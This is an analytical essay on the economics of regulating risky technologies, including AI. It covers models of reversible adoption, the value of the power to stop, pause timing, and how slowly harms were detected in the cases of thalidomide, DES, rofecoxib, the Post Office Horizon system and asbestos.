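With the same figures, full use in the first period is now best only if μ is below 0.15. At μ = 0.2, where a society that expected to learn nothing would adopt fully, the best scale is 0.69. (The manuscript's formula gives 0.94, which again doesn't match the quantity it is meant to maximise.) Society holds back about three tenths of the possible use to protect that part from the harm, so option value appears again, even though the model was built to support fast adoption.

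In this example, when μ = 0.2, full use with the power to stop is worth 0.92. The best plan without that power is worth 0.43, less than half as much.

Gans also finds that a pessimistic regulator may want a partial trial even when adoption is irreversible. At μ = 0.27, adoption would have a negative expected value if nobody learned from it. But using the technology at a scale of about 0.45 has a small positive expected value, because if no harm appeared in the first period, the regulator would consider it safe enough to expand in the second.

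### When the stop works badly

In the reversible version of this model, full use always reveals the harm, and stopping ends the damage completely. The calculations below, which are not in Gans's paper, use his figures but relax those two assumptions.

| What the stop can do | Highest acceptable probability of harm |
|---|---|
| There is no stop | 0.25 |
| Harm always shows itself, and the stop ends all damage | 0.39 |
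| Harm shows itself three times in four | 0.34 |
| Harm shows itself half the time | 0.30 |
| Half the damage continues after the stop | 0.28 |
| Three quarters of the damage continues after the stop | 0.25 |
| Harm shows itself half the time, and half the damage continues | 0.27 |

If a harmful technology causes visible harm in the first period only half the time, a first period without visible harm is only partly reassuring. Society is right to continue after it, because the technology now looks safer, but it will sometimes continue with a harmful one. As a result, the power to stop raises the limit by less than half as much as it would if harm always appeared in the first period.

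Persistent damage reduces even more the value of being able to stop. Suppose half the first-period damage recurs in the second period after society has stopped. Society then suffers damage of 2 in that period and gets no benefit. If it continued instead, it would suffer damage of 4 and get a benefit of 1, for a net loss of 3. Stopping is still better, but only by 1.

If three quarters of the damage continues after a stop, the remaining damage is 3, the same as the net loss from carrying on, so the power to stop adds nothing. If a larger share continues, society would do better to keep using the technology, even knowing it is harmful, because stopping would prevent less damage than the benefit it gives up.

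This assumes that further use doesn't add new damage to what remains from the first period. If it does, starting is less attractive with or without the power to stop, but that power still has some value. When three quarters of the first-period damage recurs, the limit is 0.25 with the power to stop and 0.18 without it. Lead in petrol would fit this version better, since each year of driving added new lead to the soil.

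In the version used in the table, the power to stop is worth:

```
δ × μ × s × [(1 − k)d − b]
```

where *s* is the chance that a harm shows itself and *k* is the share of the damage that continues. The part in square brackets is the damage that a stop prevents minus the benefit that it gives up. If it is negative, nobody should stop, and the power to do so is worth nothing.

Slow decisions and poor compliance reduce the value of the power to stop, just as poor detection does. A stop that takes effect halfway through the second period, or that half the users ignore, is worth half as much. These losses multiply. Suppose harm is detected four times in five, the stop comes a fifth of the way into the second period, and four fifths of users comply. Each step works fairly well, but the stop keeps only about half its value, and the limit drops from 0.39 to 0.31.

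The power to stop is also worth less when a society is good at repairing damage. If cheap repairs cut *d* from 4 to 2, the technology becomes more attractive, but at μ = 0.2 the value of a perfect stop falls from 0.54 to 0.18. Gans similarly describes mitigation and learning by use as substitutes. The result also fits Wildavsky's view that resilience includes much more than stopping.

### Sectors that cannot switch back

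Adoption in Gans's model is either wholly reversible or wholly irreversible. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, allow for cases in between. In their model, a new technology can spread through all the sectors of an economy. If a disaster occurs, meaning that the technology turns out to have many harmful uses, each sector already using it has a chance η of being unable to return to the old technology. Their example is schools, which may find it impossible to withdraw language models like ChatGPT even after it becomes clear that these models harm learning.

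In the model, everyone recognises the disaster at once. Every sector that can switch back does so immediately, which ends its damage. The damage continues only in sectors that cannot switch back.

Let *O* be what a sector produces with the old technology and *N* what it produces with the new one. Let *H* be the yearly damage after a disaster. It is best for the sector to adopt if:

```
N − O  >  μλη × [ O/(ρ − gO) + (H − N)/(ρ − gN) ]
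```

The left side is what the sector gains this year from the new technology. On the right, μ is the probability that a disaster is coming at all, and λ is the rate at which it arrives if it is, so μλ is roughly the chance of a disaster this year. The bracket is the loss to a sector that gets stuck, which permanently loses the output of the old technology and suffers damage beyond what the new technology produces. The discount rate is ρ, and the old and new technologies improve at rates *gO* and *gN*. Dividing by ρ − *g* gives the present value of a stream that grows at rate *g* forever.

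For example, suppose *N* is 1.2, *O* is 1 and *H* is 1.5. The discount rate is 5%, the old technology improves by 1% a year and the new one by 3%, and the chance of a disaster this year is 1%. Adoption gains 0.2 a year. The loss from being stuck is 1/0.04 + 0.3/0.02 = 40, so with a 1% chance of disaster the expected loss is 0.4η. Adoption breaks even when this equals 0.2, which happens at η = 0.5, so a sector that is more likely than not to be stuck should wait.

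If η is zero, meaning a stop is certain to work, the right side is also zero and any gain justifies adoption. The model therefore supports delay only if the stop might fail, though people often cite it in favour of slowing down.

Companies may also adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. If a company in the example expected to bear 1.3 of the 1.5, it would adopt whenever η was below two thirds. When η was between a half and two thirds, it would adopt even though society would be better off if it waited.

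Faster growth in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. If the new technology in the example improves by 4% a year instead of 3%, the second part of the loss doubles from 15 to 30, and adoption breaks even at η = 0.36. Some sectors that should adopt the technology at 3% growth should therefore hold off at 4%.

There are two reasons for this. First, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with the technology's capabilities, because misusing a more powerful technology does more harm. Second, when a technology grows fast, most of its value lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of that value. At a 5% discount rate, the first five years account for about 10% of the present value of the technology's output if output grows at 3% a year, and only about 5% if it grows at 4%.

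This result depends on damage being larger than output. If *H* were only 1 in the example, a stuck sector would still get a net benefit from the new technology after a disaster, and faster growth would increase that benefit. For sectors with such small damages, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth justifies faster adoption, though adoption should still be gradual.

They also use figures loosely based on AI to work out how quickly a technology should spread. They set the initial probability of a disaster at 20%, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to cover lesser misuses as well. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output.

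Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. On these figures, the probability falls from 20% to about 8% after twenty years and 3% after forty. The new technology should take about 40 years to reach every sector if it grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Under the formula, the faster-growing technology should start spreading sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, because its lead over the old technology widens faster. It then spreads more slowly through the sectors where damage could be greatest.

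It would not be reasonable to plan policy around "40 years", since Acemoglu and Lensman themselves stress how uncertain the inputs are.

### Learning by use or by waiting

Gans and Acemoglu and Lensman agree about most of the logic. They differ over where knowledge of harm comes from. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn as time passes, however few sectors use the technology. They think this is reasonable because people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. In Gans's model, people learn only from use. He calls the other kind "lab learning", and he compares how each kind should change first-period adoption:

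| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by use | faster | slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| Lab learning | no change | slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

An optimist here is someone who would adopt even with nothing to learn, which in the earlier example means that μ is below 0.25.

Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, bases the case for a pause on what people can learn during it. If nobody can learn anything without deploying the technology, a pause only postpones the same decision, unless people use the time to prepare for the harm.

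In the reversible case with μ = 0.3, full use is worth 0.43. Waiting for one period is worth 0.63 if a laboratory is certain to find any harm in that time, because society avoids the expected loss in the first period. The two plans are equally good if the laboratory would find a real harm about three times in four. This figure is not in Gans's paper, but it follows from his model. Whether waiting is better therefore depends on how reliably a laboratory would find the particular harm in question.

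Gans accepts that testing before release works for medicines, building materials and many physical products, but he doubts that it works when the harm depends on how people respond. A laboratory test can show that students cheat with a language model, for instance, but not how schools and students will have adapted ten years later. This is a fair point, but it may also take ten years of real use to find out, and by then the schools may be unable to go back.

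Gans's assumption about scale is more doubtful. In his model, use at 1% of full scale has only a 1% chance of revealing a harm, which is far too low for many products. If a drug seriously injures one patient in a thousand, a trial with 10,000 patients will almost certainly include several injuries, although doctors still have to trace them to the drug. If a trial at 1% of full scale revealed as much as full use, it would be worth about 0.63 at μ = 0.3, and there would be no reason to rush. Learning by use would then support Wildavsky's small doses. Gans's argument for speed depends on harms that appear only when a large part of society uses the technology, as some effects of misinformation might.

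Acemoglu and Lensman concede that early adoption may help people learn or may increase the risk, and they suggest that future research examine experiments in a few sectors. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study confined testing before release, somewhere between a laboratory and the market.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, put both kinds of learning into one model and recommend an adjustable limit on how fast a technology may grow. They point out that some side effects become visible only after enough use and enough time. If a drug causes cancer after fifteen years, giving it to ten times as many patients won't make the first cancers appear much sooner, but it will expose ten times as many people before anyone knows. Waiting without giving the drug to anyone won't reveal the cancers either. The sensible course is to give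 it to a modest number of patients, monitor them and wait.

The value of a pause may also depend on when it starts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models pauses in AI development during a period of rapid progress. A one-month pause at the start reduces cumulative hazard, a running total of the risk of catastrophe, by 0.117, which would multiply the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 1.12. Later pauses help less, and those that start after about sixteen months do more harm than good. By then the existing AI model is already dangerous, so pausing prolongs exposure to it, and little future risk remains that new knowledge could prevent.

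A pause is worth more if developers move computing power into safety research while it lasts. They then learn about twice as fast, and the first month is worth 0.255 instead of 0.117. The pattern could reverse if stronger models made later safety research much more productive. But in the main scenario, developers who wait for clear signs of danger may pause too late for it to help.

### What the models leave out

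Gans's model and Acemoglu and Lensman's model both begin with a single planner who acts for everyone, but a real stop needs companies and governments with different interests to agree. Both also leave out entrenchment, because in both models the chance of getting stuck with a technology does not rise as it spreads.

In these models, a society can return to the old technology as if it had never known the new one. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) instead treats research as irreversible, because people who have learned to build a bomb will always know how.

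More information never hurts a planner who acts alone, but it may do harm when many people react to the same news. According to *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (2026), more precise information can make an irreversible collapse more likely, because people act on it in ways that bring the collapse about. In a bank run, for example, depositors who learn that their bank is weak may destroy it by withdrawing their money. A public warning about a technology could conceivably have a similar effect, for instance by setting off a race to use the technology before a ban.

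The most serious omission is unbounded loss. In Gans's model, adoption with a perfect stop is worthwhile if the probability of harm, μ, is below (1 + δ)*b*/(*d* + δ*b*). If the damage, *d*, is 1,000 instead of 4, that limit is 0.0019, compared with 0.001 without a stop. However large *d* is, the power to stop never quite doubles the acceptable probability of harm, because it cannot prevent the damage in the first period. As *d* grows without limit, the acceptable probability falls to zero.

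If delay also carried some chance of an unlimited loss, both choices would have an expected value of minus infinity, and the model could not rank them. Acemoglu and Lensman avoid infinite benefits by assuming that the discount rate is higher than the new technology's growth rate. Otherwise the technology's future output would have infinite value today, and no finite cost could outweigh it.

They also measure damage in the same units as output and assume that society is indifferent to risk, so a large enough gain can make up for any finite loss. They acknowledge that this may not hold for existential risk, and cite the economist Charles Jones. He found that the decision to use a life-threatening technology depends crucially on how much people dislike risk and on whether there is a limit to how much consumption can improve their lives. If there is, even very rapid growth may not justify a small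 chance of extinction.

Economic Policy likewise confines Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for delay to non-existential risks, and Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. It makes sense to ask how much the power to stop is worth for harms like these, but not if the first serious harm is extinction, because there would be no second period in which to use that power.

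## Whether flawed systems fail visibly

A society may still be able to stop a technology that does limited harm, but only if someone notices the harm. Whether anyone does depends heavily on how common the same injury is among people who never used the product. The reversible version of Gans's model leaves this out, because full use always reveals a harmful technology. Many people similarly assume that if a product is bad enough, people will get hurt and everyone will find out.

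### The same harm against two backgrounds

Suppose a new product injures 100 of its 100,000 users. If the injury normally affects 1 person in 100,000, doctors would expect about one case among the users but see about 101, an excess they could notice without statistics.

Now suppose the injury is a common illness that normally affects 1 person in 20 over the same period. Doctors would expect 5,000 cases and see about 5,100. Even if the product were harmless, the number of cases would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(100,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 69. An excess of 100 is only about one and a half standard deviations, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 7% of the time.

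| | Rare injury | Common illness |
|---|---|---|
| Normal rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Cases expected among 100,000 users | 1 | 5,000 |
| Cases that occur | about 101 | about 5,100 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 69 |
| People injured before the excess is clear | about 3 | about 430 |

The last row depends on how many people must use the product before chance becomes a poor explanation for the injuries. If the injury is otherwise rare, 3,000 users are enough. The product injures three of them, when doctors would expect 0.03 cases, and the probability of three or more cases arising by chance is less than 1 in 200,000. If the injury is otherwise common, the excess doesn't reach three standard deviations until about 430,000 people have used the product and it has injured about 430.

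The figure of 1 in 20 is an estimate, and the people who choose the product may be a little older or sicker than average. If their normal rate were 5.1% instead of 5%, that alone would account for the extra 100 cases. With ten million users, chance would hardly matter, but there would be just as much doubt about whether the users were typical. To resolve that doubt, researchers need a comparison group of similar people who don't use the product.

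### What a clean trial can rule out

Before a drug goes on sale, its developers usually test it on a few thousand people. If none of them suffers a particular injury, the *rule of three* puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk of that injury at about 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of people tested.

If nobody in a drug trial of 3,000 people is injured, the risk of injury could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that risk, the chance that all 3,000 would escape injury is about 5% (0.999^3,000). If a million people then took the drug, it could injure 1,000 of them.

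The limit is weaker for smaller groups within the trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety evidence, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as one age group. If only 60 of the 3,000 people were over eighty, the trial can't rule out a 1 in 20 risk for that age group.

The rule gives an upper limit, and the true risk may be far lower. According to the same guide, using the rule to assign frequencies can make an unobserved side effect seem more common than it is. Someone who favors going ahead can fairly say that most drugs with no injuries in trials go on to harm fewer than one patient in a thousand.

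However, the rule holds only if the researchers would have seen the injury had it occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly they looked for harm and how long they followed the patients. A one-year trial can't rule out a cancer that takes twenty years to appear, even if a million people take part. The rule also doesn't help with common illnesses, because any large trial will include some heart attacks whether or not the drug causes them.

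### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. If a woman took it around the sixth or seventh week of pregnancy, it could prevent her baby's arms and legs from forming. Some babies had hands attached directly to their shoulders, a previously very rare condition called phocomelia.

According to *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*, an article about an American doctor who investigated the thalidomide disaster, people considered whether genetics, pollution or nuclear radiation had caused the deformities. In November 1961 the German physician Widukind Lenz linked them to thalidomide, and the Australian doctor William McBride suspected the same link at about that time. Thalidomide came off the German market before the end of the month.

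It is hard to think of a more visible harm than the birth defects caused by thalidomide. They were rare and striking, they appeared within months of the mother taking the drug, and most mothers had not taken it. *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil* calls the detection prompt and credits "alert practitioners". But *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* dates the first documented case to 1956, before the drug was on general sale, so detection took about five years. By the time the drug came off the market, it had injured about 10,000 children. The cases were scattered across dozens of countries, and a doctor who saw one such baby may not have known there were others.

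Thalidomide also damaged hearts, kidneys, eyes and ears. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* notes that some of this damage occurs in other conditions. If the drug had harmed only the heart, doctors might have mistaken many of its victims for ordinary cases of congenital heart disease. But according to *Thalidomide upper limb embryopathy*, up to 87% of survivors had abnormal arms or hands, which gave doctors a pattern to investigate.

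Thalidomide had another side effect that was easier to trace. Leslie Florence, a British doctor, wrote to the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had tingling feet and hands, cold toes and cramps after taking the drug for eight months or more. The symptoms subsided when they stopped taking it, so doctors could compare each patient's health with and without the drug, which they could not do for a baby whose arms had already failed to form.

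### Diethylstilbestrol

From 1938 to 1971, doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriage and premature birth. An estimated two to four million pregnant women took it or a similar drug, according to *A complete durable response of vaginal clear cell carcinoma with pembrolizumab*, a report on one patient's cancer. The report puts the risk of a rare vaginal cancer at about 1 in 750 for women exposed to DES in the womb.

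Between 1966 and 1969, doctors at Vincent Memorial Hospital in Boston treated seven young women for vaginal adenocarcinoma. *Vaginal Adenocarcinoma*, a medical review, gives their ages as 15 to 22. Vaginal cancer is rare and mostly affects women over fifty, so even seven young patients at one hospital gave doctors reason to look for a cause.

Arthur Herbst and two colleagues added an eighth patient from another Boston hospital and published their investigation in 1971. For each patient, they chose four other women born in the same hospital within five days of her. They interviewed the mothers of all 40 women about their pregnancies. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, and none of the other 32 had.

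This was strong evidence despite the small numbers. In seven of the eight groups of five, exactly one mother had taken DES, and every time it was the patient's mother. If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, the chance of this would be one in five for each group, and (1/5)⁷, or 1 in 78,125, for all seven.

The investigation came 33 years after doctors began prescribing the drug. A trial that followed 3,000 exposed daughters only until birth would have found no cancers, while one that followed them for thirty years might have found about four. For most of the 1940s and 1950s, use of DES had almost no chance of revealing this harm. In the formula for the value of the power to stop, *s* was therefore close to zero, and that power was worth almost nothing. As with the slow-acting drug that Koh and Sanguanmoo describe, giving DES to more women would have exposed more daughters without revealing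 the harm any sooner.

Doctors did not learn the full extent of the harm in 1971 either. *Cancer of the vagina* (2021) reports that most patients were between 14 and 22 at diagnosis, but a review of 420 cases found a small second peak at 42. In 2022, White, Weir and colleagues were still using American cancer registries to measure the risk as the exposed generation aged (*Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women*).

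*Cancer of the vagina* also recommends breast screening for women exposed to DES in the womb, because their risk of breast cancer is slightly higher. Breast cancer is so common that this small increase would have been very hard to spot by itself. Researchers had a reason to look for it because DES had caused a rare cancer in teenagers.

### Rofecoxib

The American company Merck introduced the painkiller rofecoxib, better known as Vioxx, in May 1999. It was easier on the stomach than older drugs, as intended, but it also caused heart attacks and strokes. Many of the people who took it were elderly and already at risk of both.

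In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) examined the records of British users of the painkiller rofecoxib who had a first heart attack, stroke or diagnosis of heart failure. The patients' average age was 74, and 42% had a history of high blood pressure. A doctor could easily attribute a heart attack in such a patient to age or high blood pressure without considering the drug.

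Few doctors seem to have considered that rofecoxib might be causing heart attacks. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, looked at the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects. The first report of a heart attack attributed to rofecoxib arrived in the last quarter of 2003, more than four years after the drug's launch. The number of reports crossed the usual statistical threshold for a warning in the last quarter of 2004, after Merck had withdrawn the drug. The biggest surges in reports came in 2006 and 2008, presumably because people had by then heard of the link.

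Merck's VIGOR trial compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that rofecoxib roughly halved the number of serious stomach problems, but that the patients who took it had more heart attacks. The trial had no placebo group, and the researchers suggested that naproxen might be protecting the heart, as aspirin does.

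That was a possible explanation. Suppose 20 patients on one drug have heart attacks and 10 on the other do. Either the first drug has doubled the risk or the second has halved it, and the trial can't show which. If a third group of the same size had taken a placebo, about 10 heart attacks in that group would have indicated that the first drug raised the risk, and about 20 would have indicated that it didn't.

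A later trial, APPROVe, did compare rofecoxib with a placebo, to test whether the drug could prevent bowel growths. It showed that rofecoxib nearly doubled the risk of cardiovascular events. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after more than 80 million people had used it.

Among patients with no history of cardiovascular disease, APPROVe found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000, which is 16 times the injury rate in the example at the start of this section. Moslemzadeh and colleagues multiply APPROVe's rate by 80 million users to estimate a potential 1.3 million extra cardiovascular events worldwide. That is probably too high, because many people took the drug only briefly, and their own British data link a higher risk only to continuous use for more than three months. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* attributes to Graham and colleagues an estimate of about 100,000 events in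 the United States. Even this lower figure is about ten times the number of children thalidomide injured.

### Errors that looked like theft

In about September 1999, the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. By early 2002 every branch was using it. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have. If a branch had less, the postmaster who ran it under contract had to make up the difference. But software errors sometimes produced a shortfall in the accounts when no money was missing.

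Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, led a public inquiry into what followed. In its first volume, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that many hundreds of people had been wrongly convicted and many thousands wrongly held responsible for losses that never happened. The Post Office brought prosecutions in England and Wales from 2000 until autumn 2013, and other authorities did so in Scotland and Northern Ireland for some years longer. The inquiry put the number of people prosecuted and convicted at about 1,000, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. About 236 went to prison, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. The inquiry also found a real possibility that 13 suicides were connected with Horizon.

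A postmaster could find a false shortfall the next time the branch balanced its books, and complaints began almost as soon as Horizon was in use. But each shortfall looked just like theft or carelessness, and the procedures for dealing with it removed much of the evidence of a fault.

In a submission to the inquiry, the Criminal Cases Review Commission (2021), which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, explained why Horizon's software errors did not appear in a branch's accounts. Horizon had no option for disputing a figure, so a postmaster had to accept it before starting the next trading period. If he paid the difference himself, the books balanced and the discrepancy disappeared. If he declared cash that he did not have, auditors could later find the shortfall and treat his declaration as a crime. A conviction then created an official record of dishonesty, with no record of a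 software error.

The Post Office also pointed to how widely and successfully people used Horizon. At one trial the prosecution called it "tried and tested", and as late as 2018 the Post Office argued that defects were minuscule compared with the system's overall operation in some 11,600 branches. But a system can work nearly all the time and still be the likely cause of a particular shortfall.

Suppose 11,600 branches balance their books every month, or about 139,000 times a year in total. If the software creates a false shortfall in one balance out of 2,000, it will create about 70 a year. If theft causes another 70, an unexplained shortfall is as likely to be a software error as a crime, even though the software is right 99.95% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show why a court could not rely on how often Horizon worked and needed to know how common its errors were compared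 with theft.

Some independent witnesses supported the postmasters. Royal Mail engineers visited a branch and saw "phantom transactions", and someone at Fujitsu wrote in a fault log that it was no longer just the postmaster's word. In other cases the Post Office's own auditors ruled out a mistake by the user. Fujitsu ignored such evidence, according to the High Court judgment that the commission quotes. Some Fujitsu employees had known before the rollout that Horizon could produce false losses, but the Post Office kept insisting that its data were accurate.

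The pattern became much harder to deny when postmasters combined their cases. They formed a campaign group in 2009, the year *Computer Weekly* first reported the problem, and about 555 of them later sued. In December 2019 the judge listed 29 bugs that both sides' evidence had established, about ten times as many as the Post Office had admitted before the case. He found evidence that 22 bugs had caused lasting errors in branch accounts. He also noted that Horizon needed more than 10,000 manual transaction corrections a week, and accepted an expert's view that this suggested something was going wrong.

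Parliament passed a law in 2024 to clear people convicted based on Horizon data. By 2026 the law had overturned 611 convictions, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026). By the end of September 2026, more than 14,000 claimants had received about £1.73 billion, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. But the inquiry has not yet published its detailed account of who knew what. Its chair wrote in July, in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026), that he was still some months from finishing the remaining five volumes.

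### What made the failures visible

In these four cases, failure was easier to see when the effect was distinctive, when it followed soon after use, and when users could be compared with similar people who had not used the technology. Independent observers also helped, as did having nobody who could put the blame elsewhere.

| | Thalidomide | DES | Rofecoxib | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctive effect | yes | yes | no | no, it looked like theft |
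| Time from use to harm | months | usually 14 years or more | often months | weeks |
| Comparison group | mothers who did not take it | mothers who did not take it | no placebo group in VIGOR, but one in APPROVe | none after early 2002 |
| Independent observers | doctors in several countries | hospital doctors | few, as Merck ran VIGOR | ignored for years |
| Other things to blame | radiation, genes | few | age, heart disease, naproxen | the postmaster |
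| From first sale or use to recognition | about 4 years | 33 years | about 5 years | about 20 years |

None of these conditions is enough by itself. Horizon's errors appeared within weeks, but the courts took about twenty years to recognise them. The cancers caused by DES took many years to develop, but once doctors started investigating, they needed only eight patients to link them to the drug.

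A good comparison group can reveal a harm even when its effects are not distinctive. Rofecoxib caused some of the most common illnesses of old age, yet when a placebo-controlled trial exposed the harm, the drug had been on the market only about a year longer than thalidomide had been when its harm was found. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to deploy a technology and watch for problems, because researchers can set up a comparison group but can't control how distinctive a harm will be.

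But once everyone adopts a technology, there is no comparison group left. While the Post Office was installing Horizon, it could have compared branches that had the system with branches still waiting for it. If shortfalls had jumped at each branch soon after installation, it would have been hard to blame them on dishonest postmasters. After early 2002, no branches were still waiting. Even before then, the comparison might have been misleading, because some branches had used an earlier program called Capture, which may also have produced false shortfalls.

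Gans argues that wider use of a technology reveals more about its harms. Wider use does produce more cases, but universal use leaves nobody to compare them with. The extra cases probably matter more than having a comparison group when the injury is rare. But if the harm is a common illness or a loss that looks ordinary, researchers may learn more from a technology that half the population uses than from one that everybody uses.

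Horizon also shows that whether a flaw is exposed depends heavily on who investigates. In England and Wales, the Post Office was the supposed victim of the theft, the investigator and the prosecutor, and postmasters could do little to examine the system themselves. English courts also presumed that computer evidence was accurate. BCS (2025), the professional body for computing, has called for a review of that presumption. The suggestion that naproxen was protecting patients also shifted blame away from rofecoxib, but other researchers could test it.

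These four cases probably give too favourable a picture, because the table can include only harms that people eventually recognised. Short remarks that many "new" hazards are old ones only recently discovered, which suggests that plenty of harms have gone unrecognised.

### Monitoring by design

Defenders of going ahead can reply that a society can set up a system to look for harm instead of relying on alert doctors or angry postmasters, and that such systems have improved. Thalidomide led many governments to ask doctors to report suspected side effects, and researchers can now also search doctors' electronic records.

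Voluntary reporting works best for harms that a doctor already finds suspicious. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of serious drug reactions go unreported, and say that reporting systems are poor at detecting delayed effects and common illnesses. Rofecoxib's late appearance in the World Health Organization's database is consistent with this. The system would probably catch another drug like thalidomide much sooner, but it offers little protection against a drug that causes heart attacks.

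Electronic records avoid part of this problem because the doctor doesn't have to suspect anything. *The Tell-Tale Heart* examined admissions to two Boston hospitals from 1997 to 2006. While rofecoxib and a similar drug, celecoxib, were both on sale, admissions for heart attacks were 18.5% higher. The rate was already two standard deviations above normal in January 2000, eight months after rofecoxib's launch, and the excess disappeared within a month of the drug's withdrawal.

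In hindsight, the excess of heart attacks in January 2000 looks like a warning, more than four and a half years before Merck stopped selling rofecoxib. The researchers who found it already knew which drug and which illness to look at. A hospital that checked 100 unrelated illnesses every month would find about two above that threshold each month by chance. Nobody could have known in January 2000 that the excess of heart attacks would last, or that it would end when Merck withdrew the drug.

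Moslemzadeh and colleagues made a more careful test, using British general practice records. They tried two methods to find out how soon after rofecoxib's launch in May 1999 the records would have revealed the danger.

The first method, a *nested case-control study*, compared 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 similar users who had not. Over the whole period, people currently taking the drug had an 18% higher risk than people who had stopped. The difference became statistically significant after three years. The estimate was about as high after two years, but there were too few cases by then to rule out chance.

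The second, a *case-crossover study*, compared patients with themselves at an earlier time, much as Florence's patients could compare life on and off thalidomide. Patients had been exposed to rofecoxib in 42% of the three-month periods just before a cardiovascular event, but in 29% of the earlier periods. By this method, rofecoxib was associated with an 83% higher risk, and the method would have detected the increase after two years.

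A study of Danish records that Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite found much the same: detection was possible after a year and a half by one method and three and a half years by another. Patadia and colleagues searched databases from several European countries without specifying a suspected link in advance and found the signal four years earlier than voluntary reporting did, so the improvement doesn't come only from knowing which link to look for.

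The shortest times are still open to doubt. As Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge, a case-crossover study exaggerates the risk when use of a drug is rising, because everyone is then more likely to be taking it now than a year ago. Use of a new drug tends to rise fastest soon after its launch, which is when this method produced its earliest warning. Its estimate after two years was almost four times the normal risk (confidence interval 1.9 to 8.3), far above its estimate for the whole period.

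A regulator would also have to watch many drugs at once. If it checked 1,000 harmless drugs against 100 illnesses, with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm for each pair, it would get 2,500 false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce that number, but the regulator would take longer to detect real harms. Only about 4% of new drugs are withdrawn because of serious side effects that the trials missed, so a regulator that acted on every alarm would restrict many safe ones.

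These methods also work only for certain harms. A case-crossover study suits a sudden event and a drug that people take on and off. It would not have found the cancers caused by DES, because the daughters were exposed in the womb and fell ill many years later. To find those cancers, someone would have had to keep each mother's prescriptions and her daughter's records for decades and link the two.

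Many technologies also lack anything like a prescription record, which shows which drug a patient received and when. Nobody keeps a comparable list of which software influenced which decision. Horizon was even harder to monitor because the system that made the errors also produced the accounts in which people looked for them. Better monitoring would have required a separate count of the money, or someone outside the Post Office and Fujitsu with access to the fault logs.

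Monitoring can therefore shorten the detection lag considerably, but somebody has to plan it before the harm is known. The British records that Moslemzadeh and colleagues used go back to 1987, and researchers had described the case-crossover method by 1991. The means of checking rofecoxib existed when it went on sale, but only a retrospective study showed what monitoring could have found.

An earlier signal might not have been enough to get rofecoxib withdrawn, either. The faster British method would have detected the risk in about May 2001. By then the VIGOR results, which included unexplained heart attacks, had been in print for six months, and the drug stayed on sale for more than three years afterwards.

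## The delay between a warning and a decision

The delay over rofecoxib was short compared with those over asbestos and leaded petrol, which companies kept selling for most of a century after the first reports that they were making workers ill.

### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire. Large-scale mining began at Thetford in Canada in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers were making more than a hundred asbestos products, according to Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. A government medical inspector examined the dust under a microscope and saw jagged particles like glass.

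A year later Montague Murray, a London doctor, saw a man of 33 who had worked with asbestos for fourteen years. The man said he was the only survivor of ten people from the same workroom. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories were now doing more to control dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease, and nobody checked what had happened to the other nine workers. Also in 1906, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who worked in asbestos textiles.

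The first proper survey of British asbestos workers, published in 1930, covered 363 people. It found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in a quarter of them and in 66% of those with at least twenty years in the job. The government introduced dust controls in 1931, and workers in one factory could see the clock on the wall for the first time, according to Imperial College London's *The Asbestos Story* (2018). But the rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process and did not protect people who installed or handled the finished products, and there were two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

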